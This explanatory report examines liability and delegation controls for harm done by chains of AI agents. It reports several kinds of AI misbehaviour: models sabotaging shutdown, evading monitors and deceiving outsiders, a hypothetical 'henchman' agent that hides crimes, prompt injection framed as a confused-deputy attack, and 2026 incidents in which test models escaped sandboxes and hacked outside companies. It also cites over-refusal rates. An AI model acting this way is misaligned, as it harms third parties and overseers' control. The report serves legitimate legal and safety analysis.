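The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes a form of strict liability. It covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

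An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. They can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it. These rules should help people who have no access to an AI agent's logs.

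Manufacturers are not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under their control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Matthias worried that learning machines would behave in ways no test could have revealed, so this defence leaves part of the responsibility gap open. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that member states may depart from the defence. Finland plans to continue excluding it, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering.

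The directive works through national laws, and many countries were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany published its new law in its official gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. Where a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company and may have to rely on the old law.

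Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Developers update AI agents often, so agents already on the market may soon fall under the new rules.

These rules would not help the rival, which is a company with a purely financial loss. Only human beings can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If one of the rival's workers had broken a leg in a hurried evacuation, the worker could have claimed against the subagent's developer, provided the subagent was defective. The tasker's part in the accident would not have reduced what the developer owed. The subagent's deployer would be liable under these rules only if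 it also counted as a manufacturer, for example because it had built the software for its own use or substantially modified it.

### Components chosen while the product is running

Product liability law has long dealt with goods made from other companies' parts. Under the American component parts doctrine, the maker of a sound part is usually not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product. If a boiler explodes because its maker fitted a sound valve in the wrong place, the boiler maker is liable. The valve maker is liable if its valve was defective, or if the company took a substantial part in the design that caused the harm.

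Srinivasan points out that this assumes a fixed set of parts chosen in advance. When an orchestrator picks its subagents during a job, it is unclear whether its developer has "assembled" anything. The boiler maker could have tested the valve before selling the boiler, but the orchestrator's developer cannot test a combination that does not yet exist. Treating the developer as the assembler would make it liable for strangers' software, but treating each AI agent as a separate product could leave nobody responsible for harm that arises only from how the agents work together.

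The European Union's wording is more flexible. Something can be a component merely by being "inter-connected" with a product, and a manufacturer is liable for a defective component if the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. A developer that designs an orchestrator to work with any AI agent using a standard such as A2A has arguably consented in advance to connections with all of them. But courts have yet to decide whether consent can be that general, or whether another company's subagent is a component rather than a separate service.

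The maker of a component also has a defence if the defect resulted from the finished product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. In the warehouse case, the subagent's developer might blame the wording of the orchestrator's request. But the orchestrator generated that request during the job and its developer never saw it, so it may not count as the manufacturer's instruction. The subagent's developer could argue instead that the orchestrator was badly designed. If a court rejected that defence and treated the subagent as a defective component, the worker with the broken leg could recover the full amount from either developer.

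## The view that the AI system itself should carry legal duties

In the warehouse example, the false script came from the subagent, yet the rules discussed so far put responsibility only on people and companies. Some lawyers would place duties on AI agents too, but they disagree about how. One proposal would require developers to build AI agents that obey the law. Another would create a new kind of company, run by AI agents, that pays for the harm they do. The most radical proposal would let courts convict AI systems of crimes.

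### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, worry about a type of AI agent they call a "henchman", which is loyal to its user and treats the law only as a source of risk. Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, it obeys laws when breaking them would be too risky for the user. It might be a better accomplice than a human, because it would not give evidence in return for a lighter sentence and its user could erase its memory. It might even hide its crimes from the user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. Some customers would want such an agent, since every law it respects makes it slightly less useful to them.

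The paper proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal acts even when their users order them. The law would also treat AI agents as "legal actors", with duties but no rights. Rights and duties don't always go together, since young children have rights but few legal duties. Some critics regard AI agents as mere tools. The paper argues in response that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

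That example mostly supports a duty on the knife's maker. But a duty on the AI agent itself has a practical use, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention only in a footnote. Respondeat superior requires a wrong by the employee, and AI agents currently have no duties to breach. If they had the duties of a human in the same job, a court could find that an agent had breached one and hold the deployer liable.

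Many legal duties depend on a state of mind, which courts already have to infer from outward evidence when the defendant is human. With an AI agent, courts might presume that it "knows" any information in its input, and look for signs of intention in its instructions and written reasoning. That reasoning is imperfect evidence because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

The proposal is more limited than its name suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about core criminal, constitutional and tort law, and they accept that an AI agent may sometimes have to take a legal risk. They would require governments to show that AI agents obey the law before using them in sensitive roles. They are unsure what to require of private businesses, such as the two companies in the warehouse example.

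### The Roman peculium

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main precedent for imposing legal duties without granting rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. Roman slavery still comes up often in this debate because Roman lawyers had to decide who paid when slaves, who could not own property, did business.

Enslaved people in Rome had no rights, and nobody could enforce an agreement against them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*. But a master could let an enslaved person manage a fund called a peculium. The fund and anything bought with it legally belonged to the master. If a deal went wrong, the other party could claim against the master, usually only up to the fund's value. If the fund held 1,000 sesterces and the debt was 3,000, the creditor could recover at most 1,000, unless the master had ordered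 the deal. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, describe several such remedies that coexisted and balanced the interests of masters and their trading partners.

The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital peculium for robots. Izumo's *Digital Specific Property of Robots* discusses this as an alternative to making robots legal persons. The Roman peculium shows that the law can attach the results of an actor's dealings to a fund without recognising the actor as a person. It is weaker evidence that the actor can owe enforceable duties, since the creditor sued the master.

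The peculium also covered business debts rather than wrongs. If an enslaved person stole or damaged something, the master had to pay compensation or hand over the enslaved person to the victim. The rival in the warehouse example is the victim of a wrong, and it would have no use for a copy of the subagent. Cursi (2026), a professor of Roman law, argues in *IA* that the slave's status is not a meaningful parallel for AI liability. Unlike AI systems, enslaved people were human beings with their own reasons to look after the fund, which some used to buy their freedom.

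### A company run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with the difficulty of telling which AI agent did what. In its invented example, set in 2030, a user lets an AI agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults AI agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to the user's home because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody accepts responsibility for the one that approved the connection.

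Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI agents run and publicly identified humans own. It could hold money, sign contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. An AI manager would hold its digital key and could give other AI agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. Anything an AI agent did with the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp could not deny liability as an ordinary company sometimes can when an employee was pursuing personal aims outside the job. Its owners could normally lose only the money they had put in.

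To explain why human liability is not enough, Arbel and colleagues imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree in a world where the law can hold only Walmart liable. The company may have had no way to foresee or prevent the killings, but the employee could have chosen not to commit them. They think AI agents can respond to penalties too, because agents need money and computing power for almost any goal. An AI manager would therefore have a reason to supervise its subagents, and badly managed A-corps would go out of business.

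This is plausible for a manager with long-term goals. It is less plausible for a subagent that exists for two minutes. Much therefore depends on the permissions the manager chooses. In the paper's online simulation, real models adjust their behaviour as legal penalties change. This is evidence that models can take a known penalty into account, but not that they would do so reliably in the middle of a long job.

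### Prosecuting an AI system

In 2010 the criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy argued that an AI system could be guilty of a crime if it performed the forbidden act with the knowledge or intention that the offence requires. He suggested equivalents of human punishments, such as deleting the software in place of execution and taking it out of use in place of prison.

Supporters can point out that courts already convict companies, which are not human either. But a fine costs a company's owners money and gives its managers a reason to change how it operates. An AI system has no owners in that sense and no money, unless it works through something like an A-corp. Prosecuting it would require major changes to criminal law, and better rules for developers and deployers could probably provide the same benefits.

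Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, also write about crimes by AI systems but do not want to convict them. In their example, an AI trading agent manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. No human planned the manipulation, and the AI agent lacks the qualities that would make punishment legitimate. They propose deterring such systems through a scheme separate from criminal law, in which AI agents treat criminal penalties as costs. *AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, compares AI agents to children, who can act intentionally but whom courts cannot punish. But designers can build a deterrent into an AI agent, and the project proposes punishing people who fail to do so or who delegate carelessly.

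Such deterrence could produce the henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues fear. Suppose a lie is worth $500 to the user, the fine is $10,000, and the chance of being caught is one in 50. The expected fine is $200, so an AI agent that only compared the gain with the expected fine would lie. A designer could make the agent treat the fine as certain, but then it would almost never lie for gains below $10,000, much as if it had a rule against lying.

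### Copies and empty companies

Deleting a guilty AI agent achieves little if its developer is running thousands of identical copies. Deletion might not even deter the agent if it treats its copies as a continuation of itself. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Those models resisted more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models may try less hard to avoid a shutdown if other copies survive.

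The problem is serious for Hallevy's proposal but not for the other two. An A-corp's money is at risk whichever copy did the harm, so a court does not need to identify which one was responsible. Law-following AI relies mainly on design, and a developer that corrects a model can correct every copy it runs.

Another weakness of A-corps is that their owners may leave them with almost no money. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can make owners pay personally if they have underfunded a company, mixed its money with their own or used the company for fraud. But courts do not always do so. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi sued a man who allegedly ran his fleet through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable. Arbel and colleagues want judges to be stricter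 with A-corps, but requiring each A-corp to carry adequate insurance would protect victims more reliably.

### Personhood as a shield

Some also fear that companies will blame a legally recognised AI system to protect themselves. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill against AI personhood wants to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime.

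O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an AI agent's duties would add to those of its developer and user rather than replace them. Under the A-corp proposal, owners who ordered a wrong or negligently created a dangerous AI system would remain personally liable. Blameless owners would lose no more than their investment, whereas a blameless deployer can owe the full damages under employer liability (respondeat superior). Victims would therefore be better off with an A-corp than with nobody to sue, but worse off than under employer liability.

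Some US states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and North Dakota and Utah followed in 2023 and 2024. Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature sent a bill to the governor in April. The Regulatory Review still listed that bill as pending on 29 June, along with bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court.

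The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* would prevent government bodies from recognising AI, land, weather, plants and astronomical objects as legal persons. The Regulatory Review's opinion article objects that none of the laws or bills has an expiry date or provides for a review as the science of AI develops.

Such laws would make it very hard to prosecute an AI system, but they do not clearly rule out duties without personhood. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The law-following AI proposal would not give AI any rights. The A-corp is a harder case because the legal person would be a company owned by humans but run by AI agents. Ohio's bill would deny AI systems legal rights as managers or property owners, according to *Most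 States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws* (2026). Ordinary company law is also an obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

### Would an AI agent refuse an unlawful hand-off?

Law-following AI is the only one of these proposals that directly requires an AI agent to refuse unlawful tasks. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that governments could use AI agents that deal only with other agents that are verifiably law-following. An A-corp's manager would have a financial reason to question an unlawful task, but a weaker one if another A-corp would bear the liability. Under Nerantzi and Sartor's scheme, an AI agent would refuse only if the penalty it took into account outweighed the gain.

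Developers already train models to avoid illegal acts. By early 2025, OpenAI had instructed its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic had instructed Claude to prefer responses with the least connection to illegal activity. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.5 refused 85 to 99% of the requests it should have refused, but complied with only 71 to 85% of acceptable ones. These figures, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, come from an old model and are weak evidence of how an AI agent would handle tasks from another agent.

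The real cases are less encouraging. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude subagents helped with intrusions after the human operators lied about having permission. An AI agent that is willing to obey the law may still help break it if it does not know the facts that make an act illegal. In AISI's 2026 tests, AI agents tried to deceive outsiders despite their safety training, though the institute had turned off the filters against cyber misuse.

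Some harmful plans may contain no illegal step for an AI system to refuse. Surveillance divided into innocent errands, as in JURIST's example, could be one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover acts that are harmless when a human does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

### The warehouse call under each proposal

The firm's orchestrator had nothing to refuse, because asking whether a warehouse has opened is lawful. The other company's subagent should have stopped when it wrote a claim about the fire inspectorate that its information didn't support. If the law gave the subagent a duty not to deceive, a court could treat the script as a wrong, and the other company could be liable under respondeat superior. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that lawmakers might let victims recover purely financial losses from careless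 developers or deployers whose AI agents act unlawfully. That would remove one of the main obstacles to the rival's $90,000 claim.

Suppose instead that the other company had run its subagent through an A-corp with $20,000. The A-corp itself would have hired the tasker, and it could not argue that the subagent had exceeded its powers. If the rival proved deceit, the rival could collect the $20,000 but would need grounds for making the owners pay the remaining $70,000. The firm's own A-corp would probably owe nothing.

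Convicting the subagent would not compensate the rival, and the other company could start a new copy the next day. A built-in deterrent would have helped only if it had outweighed the value of the answer before the call. If the other company had left the deterrent out, its managers or the subagent's designers would be the ones to punish.

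## The view that authority and oversight should be built into each hand-off

Punishing someone or awarding damages after the warehouse call does not undo the closure, and both depend on evidence that may not exist. The rival would need to know which company's AI agent wrote the script, what that agent had permission to do, and who gave it permission. Many engineers therefore want every hand-off to include limits the recipient cannot exceed and to leave a record others can check.

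*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, sets three conditions for any important action by an AI agent. An investigator should be able to trace it to a person, it should stay within what that person delegated, and the person should be able to contest it afterwards. The review found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three along the whole delegation chain.

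Liability rules can sometimes work without these mechanisms. Jake Moffatt won his claim against Air Canada over its chatbot without a chain of signed records, because he had dealt with only one company. The warehouse case involves two companies and a tasker, and either company could plausibly blame the other.

### A program that misused its own authority

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example of the problem, an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own folder, where it kept statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same folder. Users could tell the compiler where to save some optional notes. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file, gave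 its name as the place to save the notes, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

Hardy asked who was to blame, since the code that saved the notes had been correct when it was written and became unsafe only when someone later gave the compiler permission to write in the folder. He called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which it was using. The engineers added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would then have needed a capability for the billing file and did not have one.

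The problem recurs with AI agents. An agent that can read its user's email may follow a stranger's instructions in a message, which in effect lets the stranger use the user's authority. Surapani and colleagues treat this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, as a case of the confused deputy.

The subagent in the warehouse example also had two sources of authority. The firm had asked it a question, and its own company had given it an account for hiring people. If authority had to come with the request, the subagent could have hired a tasker only if the firm's request included permission to hire. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody is known to have tricked the subagent, and its company may have wanted it to hire people for customers.

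### Permissions that can only shrink

An AI agent in such a system can pass on some or all of its permissions but can never add to them. For example, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a token that lets the recipient read files in one project folder and do nothing else. The recipient could add restrictions before passing the token on.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a simple rule for calculating what the recipient gets:

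permission received = permission the parent holds ∩ permission the recipient's role allows

The symbol ∩ means whatever the two have in common. Suppose the firm allows web searches, phone calls and spending up to $50, while the subagent's role allows web searches, phone calls, hiring people and spending up to $200. The subagent would receive permission to search, make calls and spend up to $50, but not to hire anyone. Separate software does the calculation, so the AI agent cannot decide that an exception is reasonable.

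The same paper sets six ceilings for a whole session, covering the number of hand-offs, the total damage the chain could do, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the combination of actions across domains, and computing costs. Each ceiling can fall along the chain but never rise. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also includes a limit on the number of hand-offs and an option to require several people to approve a delegation. If the firm had allowed only the hand-off from its orchestrator to the subagent, the subagent could not have passed the job to a tasker.

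*AgentCap* (2026) describes how a system might enforce such limits. Each AI agent signs the permission it passes on. The system then works back from the last recipient to the original grant, checking that every signature is genuine, that no agent has passed on more authority than it received, and that nobody has revoked any of the permissions. It does not rely on earlier checks, so revoking a permission early in the chain stops everything that depends on it.

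This approach is weakest at the first grant of permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop later hand-offs from widening a permission, but that an AI model may choose the original permission. If that permission is too broad, every agent or person further down the chain can receive too much access without breaking a rule.

Permissions also work better for files and payments than for conduct. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose basing limits mainly on resources, such as folders, databases and websites, because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. They consider instructions in everyday language too ambiguous to rely on alone, since people and AI models may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". But an agent with permission to phone a warehouse can still lie during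 the call.

Checking each act separately also does not reveal what the acts do in combination. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit such combinations among the main unsolved problems. In JURIST's surveillance example, each errand could pass every check while the errands together revealed someone's daily movements.

### Proof of who asked

South and colleagues propose three digital tokens to show who authorised an AI agent. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, which links the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons. A booking site could check the tokens before selling a ticket and enforce the user's spending limit itself. That would be safer than giving an agent a card number and asking it to stay within a budget.

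The proposal also covers hand-offs between companies. In one example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with its understanding of the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the project-management agent approves this, and the system logs it. This could catch a misunderstanding before it causes harm, but a hurried user might miss a mistake. The company that receives the request must also enforce the limits it agreed to.

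When something goes wrong, investigators need to find the particular AI agent involved. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggest giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as each aircraft has a tail number. The ID could link to the deployer, to reports of past incidents, and to any AI systems that created the instance or that it created.

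Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose AI agent makes scam calls through subagents run by several deployers. Each subagent gives its ID to the telephone service. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user, perhaps after getting a warrant for the deployers' logs. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might manage this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so IDs might only save time. They also warn that criminals could forge or borrow IDs, and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that thieves could steal IDs or use them to target particular users.

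Records also have to remain checkable when work moves to another provider. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) has each deployer sign a short digital fingerprint of every output it releases, together with evidence of who authorised each hand-off. Anyone given these records can check them, even if the companies share no log. The paper compares three designs. In two, only the receiving company authorises the record of a hand-off, so a thief with that company's signing key could forge the work's origin. In the third, the sending company must also sign, so the receiving company's key alone is not enough to forge it.

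With the third design, the other company could not forge a request from the firm, and the firm would struggle to deny one that it had signed. But a signed request for the warehouse's opening date would not show that the firm wanted anyone to lie. The fingerprint could prove that a surviving copy of the script was genuine, but nobody could reconstruct a lost script from it.

### Stop points

Tomašev and colleagues also address long chains, in which no user can reasonably audit a subagent several hand-offs away. They propose a "liability firebreak", a point agreed in advance where an AI agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. Since an AI agent cannot legally owe money, its deployer would have to accept the liability.

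Elsewhere in the chain, liability would follow the contracts. If company A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, B would be liable to A for C's failure and could then claim against C. B would also check C's work and send A a signed report, so A would need to judge only whether B is a competent supervisor.

A company's promise to accept liability would protect customers better than outsiders. The paper describes accepting liability as, in effect, insuring the user, but the rival in the warehouse example is not the user and has no contract with anyone in the chain. The rival would benefit only if the other company's promise covered outsiders or the law made that company liable to them.

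Stop points should still affect what companies do before any harm occurs. In the earlier example of strict liability, a research job was worth $250 to the deployer but caused an average of $900 in harm without a human check. A deployer that had to accept that liability and could pay it would do better to stop and ask, but one with no assets might accept it and carry on.

Tomašev and colleagues would apply stricter controls to irreversible acts, such as sending an email outside the company. A phone call is also irreversible. They also suggest using AP2, a payment standard in which a user signs a "mandate" allowing an AI agent to spend up to a set amount. They say this would cap the potential loss, but it caps only what the agent can spend. A $25 mandate would have covered the call that cost the rival $90,000. In this case, requiring approval before an AI agent hires anyone would have been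 more useful than requiring it above a certain price.

The paper proposes a design and reports no trial of stop points. According to its review of existing standards, A2A had no standard place for a chain of signatures and accepted a task marked complete without further checks. The Model Context Protocol could give an AI agent access to a tool but had no built-in way to make that access read-only.

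Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can promise anything on another's behalf, so each recipient is responsible for what it accepts, and owners have ultimate responsibility for their AI agents. This is a good reason to put checks where work is received, since a sender's instruction does not ensure that the recipient will comply. Applied strictly, this principle would be hard on the tasker, who was the last to accept the work and knew the least about it. However, Burgess allows the balance of blame to shift towards anyone who ran an AI agent under negligent policies.

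### Where the false script would stop

Suppose both companies in the warehouse example used signed permissions, IDs and a stop point before hiring. The firm has set a spending limit of $50.

| Point in the chain | Control | Effect on the false script |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator passes on the question | The subagent gets no more permission than the firm gave | Stops it if the firm excluded phone calls; otherwise the subagent can continue |
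| The subagent writes the script | Another AI model compares the script with the subagent's information | May stop it, because nothing supports the claim about the fire inspectorate |
| The subagent tries to hire a tasker | It needs permission to hire, and must then accept liability or ask a person | Stops it if hiring is excluded, or if a person reads the script and refuses; lets it through if the other company accepts liability |
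| The subagent pays the tasker | Spending limit | Lets it through, because $25 is below $50 |
| The tasker phones the warehouse | ID and signed record | Lets it through, but preserves evidence |

A ban on hiring is the most dependable of these controls because nobody has to judge whether the script is honest. But it would also prevent the subagent from paying someone to walk past the warehouse and look, so a firm that wanted an answer might well allow hiring. If the ban did not cover phone calls, a subagent with a synthetic voice could tell the same lie itself.

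The person who answers the phone is also outside the system. A website can check a token before it accepts an order, but the warehouse employee has only the caller's claim to represent the fire inspectorate.

### What official bodies ask for

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official guidance. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, announced the first version on 22 January. It advises organisations to limit what AI agents can do and to choose the points at which a person must approve an action. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA, the government agency that wrote it, recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and advises organisations to define what they and their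 suppliers are each responsible for. Its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, favours approval rules that the surrounding system enforces, because an agent may "forget" a rule that appears only in its instructions.

One of its case studies describes Dayos, an automation company that uses an AI agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether human review was practical. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, need no engineer, though a reviewer examines a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says the system saves it $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates.

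In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations might identify AI agents, control what they can access, and link their actions to the people who authorised them. NIST asked for comments on using existing identity standards, including OAuth. The paper was a step towards voluntary guidance and created no legal duties.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and the Act mentions the tendency to trust a machine too much. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed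 them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include checking whether a warehouse has opened. It does cover recruitment and access to self-employment, so an AI agent that selects people for work might count as high-risk. The Act could therefore require human oversight of how the subagent chose its tasker without requiring anyone to read the script.

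### When approval becomes a habit

Human approval works only if the person has time to think. If a company's AI agents took 2,000 steps a day and each review lasted 30 seconds, one person would need nearly 17 hours to review them all. Dayos sends 30% of requests to engineers for approval, and reviewing that share of the steps would still take five hours. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every step is impractical at scale.

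People who receive too many requests may also approve them without reading them. South and colleagues call this "prompt fatigue", and Tomašev and colleagues make a similar argument. Both groups draw on research into alarms and automation, and neither tested people supervising a delegation chain. The danger is plausible, but these papers do not show how quickly it develops or how many bad requests get through.

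Tomašev and colleagues would let routine steps proceed and make approval more demanding when the stakes or uncertainty rise, for example by asking the reviewer to give a reason. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the AI agent and how long they take, since a manager who approves every script within two seconds probably isn't reading them. But these measures depend on the system identifying which steps are risky, and a false script can look like a routine phone call.

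Approval can also move blame to the wrong person. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little real control is there mainly to absorb liability. A junior employee who must clear hundreds of requests a day could end up in that position. It would be fairer to ask whether the employer gave them enough time, information and authority to refuse.

Software can monitor more steps than people can, but according to recent system cards, models sometimes evade monitors. Checks also take time and money, so deployers that skip them can offer a cheaper and faster service. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want compulsory minimum checks for some kinds of work, such as financial transactions and handling health data.

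Records cover only the parties that take part. A user can choose a deployer that does not issue IDs, or run an AI agent without a deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could restrict AI agents without IDs, particularly services that agents use to contact people, such as telephone networks and crowdwork platforms. They point to HTTPS, the standard for secure websites, which became normal without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it. A labour platform could put similar pressure on the company that runs the subagent. The telephone network could do less in the warehouse case, because the tasker used an ordinary phone and the network would have recorded only the tasker's number.

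## Whose intention counts when nobody ordered the harmful act

Even complete records of the warehouse call might not show whether anybody wanted a lie. The five views differ first on how much that intention matters. It is decisive under the innocent-agent doctrine and irrelevant under strict liability. Employer liability falls in between, because the rival's most likely claim is deceit, which has its own mental element.

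The problem became practical in the summer of 2026, when four large AI developers disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. None of the developers reported that an employee had ordered the break-ins.

### What the companies reported

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Its models were taking a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

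OpenAI's longer report in August was more damaging. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had seen models leaving the test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July, resumed testing on 7 July, and did not prevent the attack that began on 10 July.

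Accounts also differ on who noticed the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The difference affects what OpenAI's staff could have known while they still had time to stop the attack.

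OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that provided the tests.

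The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, twice assuming that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

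Meta announced on 6 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the incident to a mistake by its testing partner. Google had made a similar disclosure by late September.

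Anthropic did instruct Claude to break into a computer, but one it had permission to attack. Its position resembles that of someone who sends a locksmith to the wrong house by mistake. OpenAI's position is harder to defend because its staff had several weeks of warnings that its models were getting out.

### Why prosecutors doubt that the hacking law applies

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of its central offences is "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Congress replaced the original word, "knowingly", in 1986 to focus the offence on people who clearly meant to get in.

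*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, who calls it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the break-ins. He thinks that even if an AI agent acts intentionally in some sense, its intention would be hard to attribute to the company.

An important difference between AI agents and employees is that an AI agent has no guilty mind to attribute to the company. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to improve the company's test results, prosecutors might well have been able to charge the company too. Federal courts can attribute an employee's guilty mind to the employer under *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which a railway's manager had paid illegal rebates to sugar refiners. They generally require that the employee acted within the scope of the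 job and at least partly for the employer's benefit.

Some of the agents' written reasoning would be very incriminating if a person had written it. The research nonprofit METR, which examined the OpenAI incident independently, found that some agents had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", according to the lawsuit that Bot Mutiny covers. For now, such a passage is evidence of what OpenAI's staff would have learned by reading the agents' reasoning at the time, but it does not show that they read it.

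Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests AI agents recklessly. One offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers damage caused recklessly, but only if the access that led to it was intentional. A company that tested its agents recklessly would therefore not clearly be guilty of that offence.

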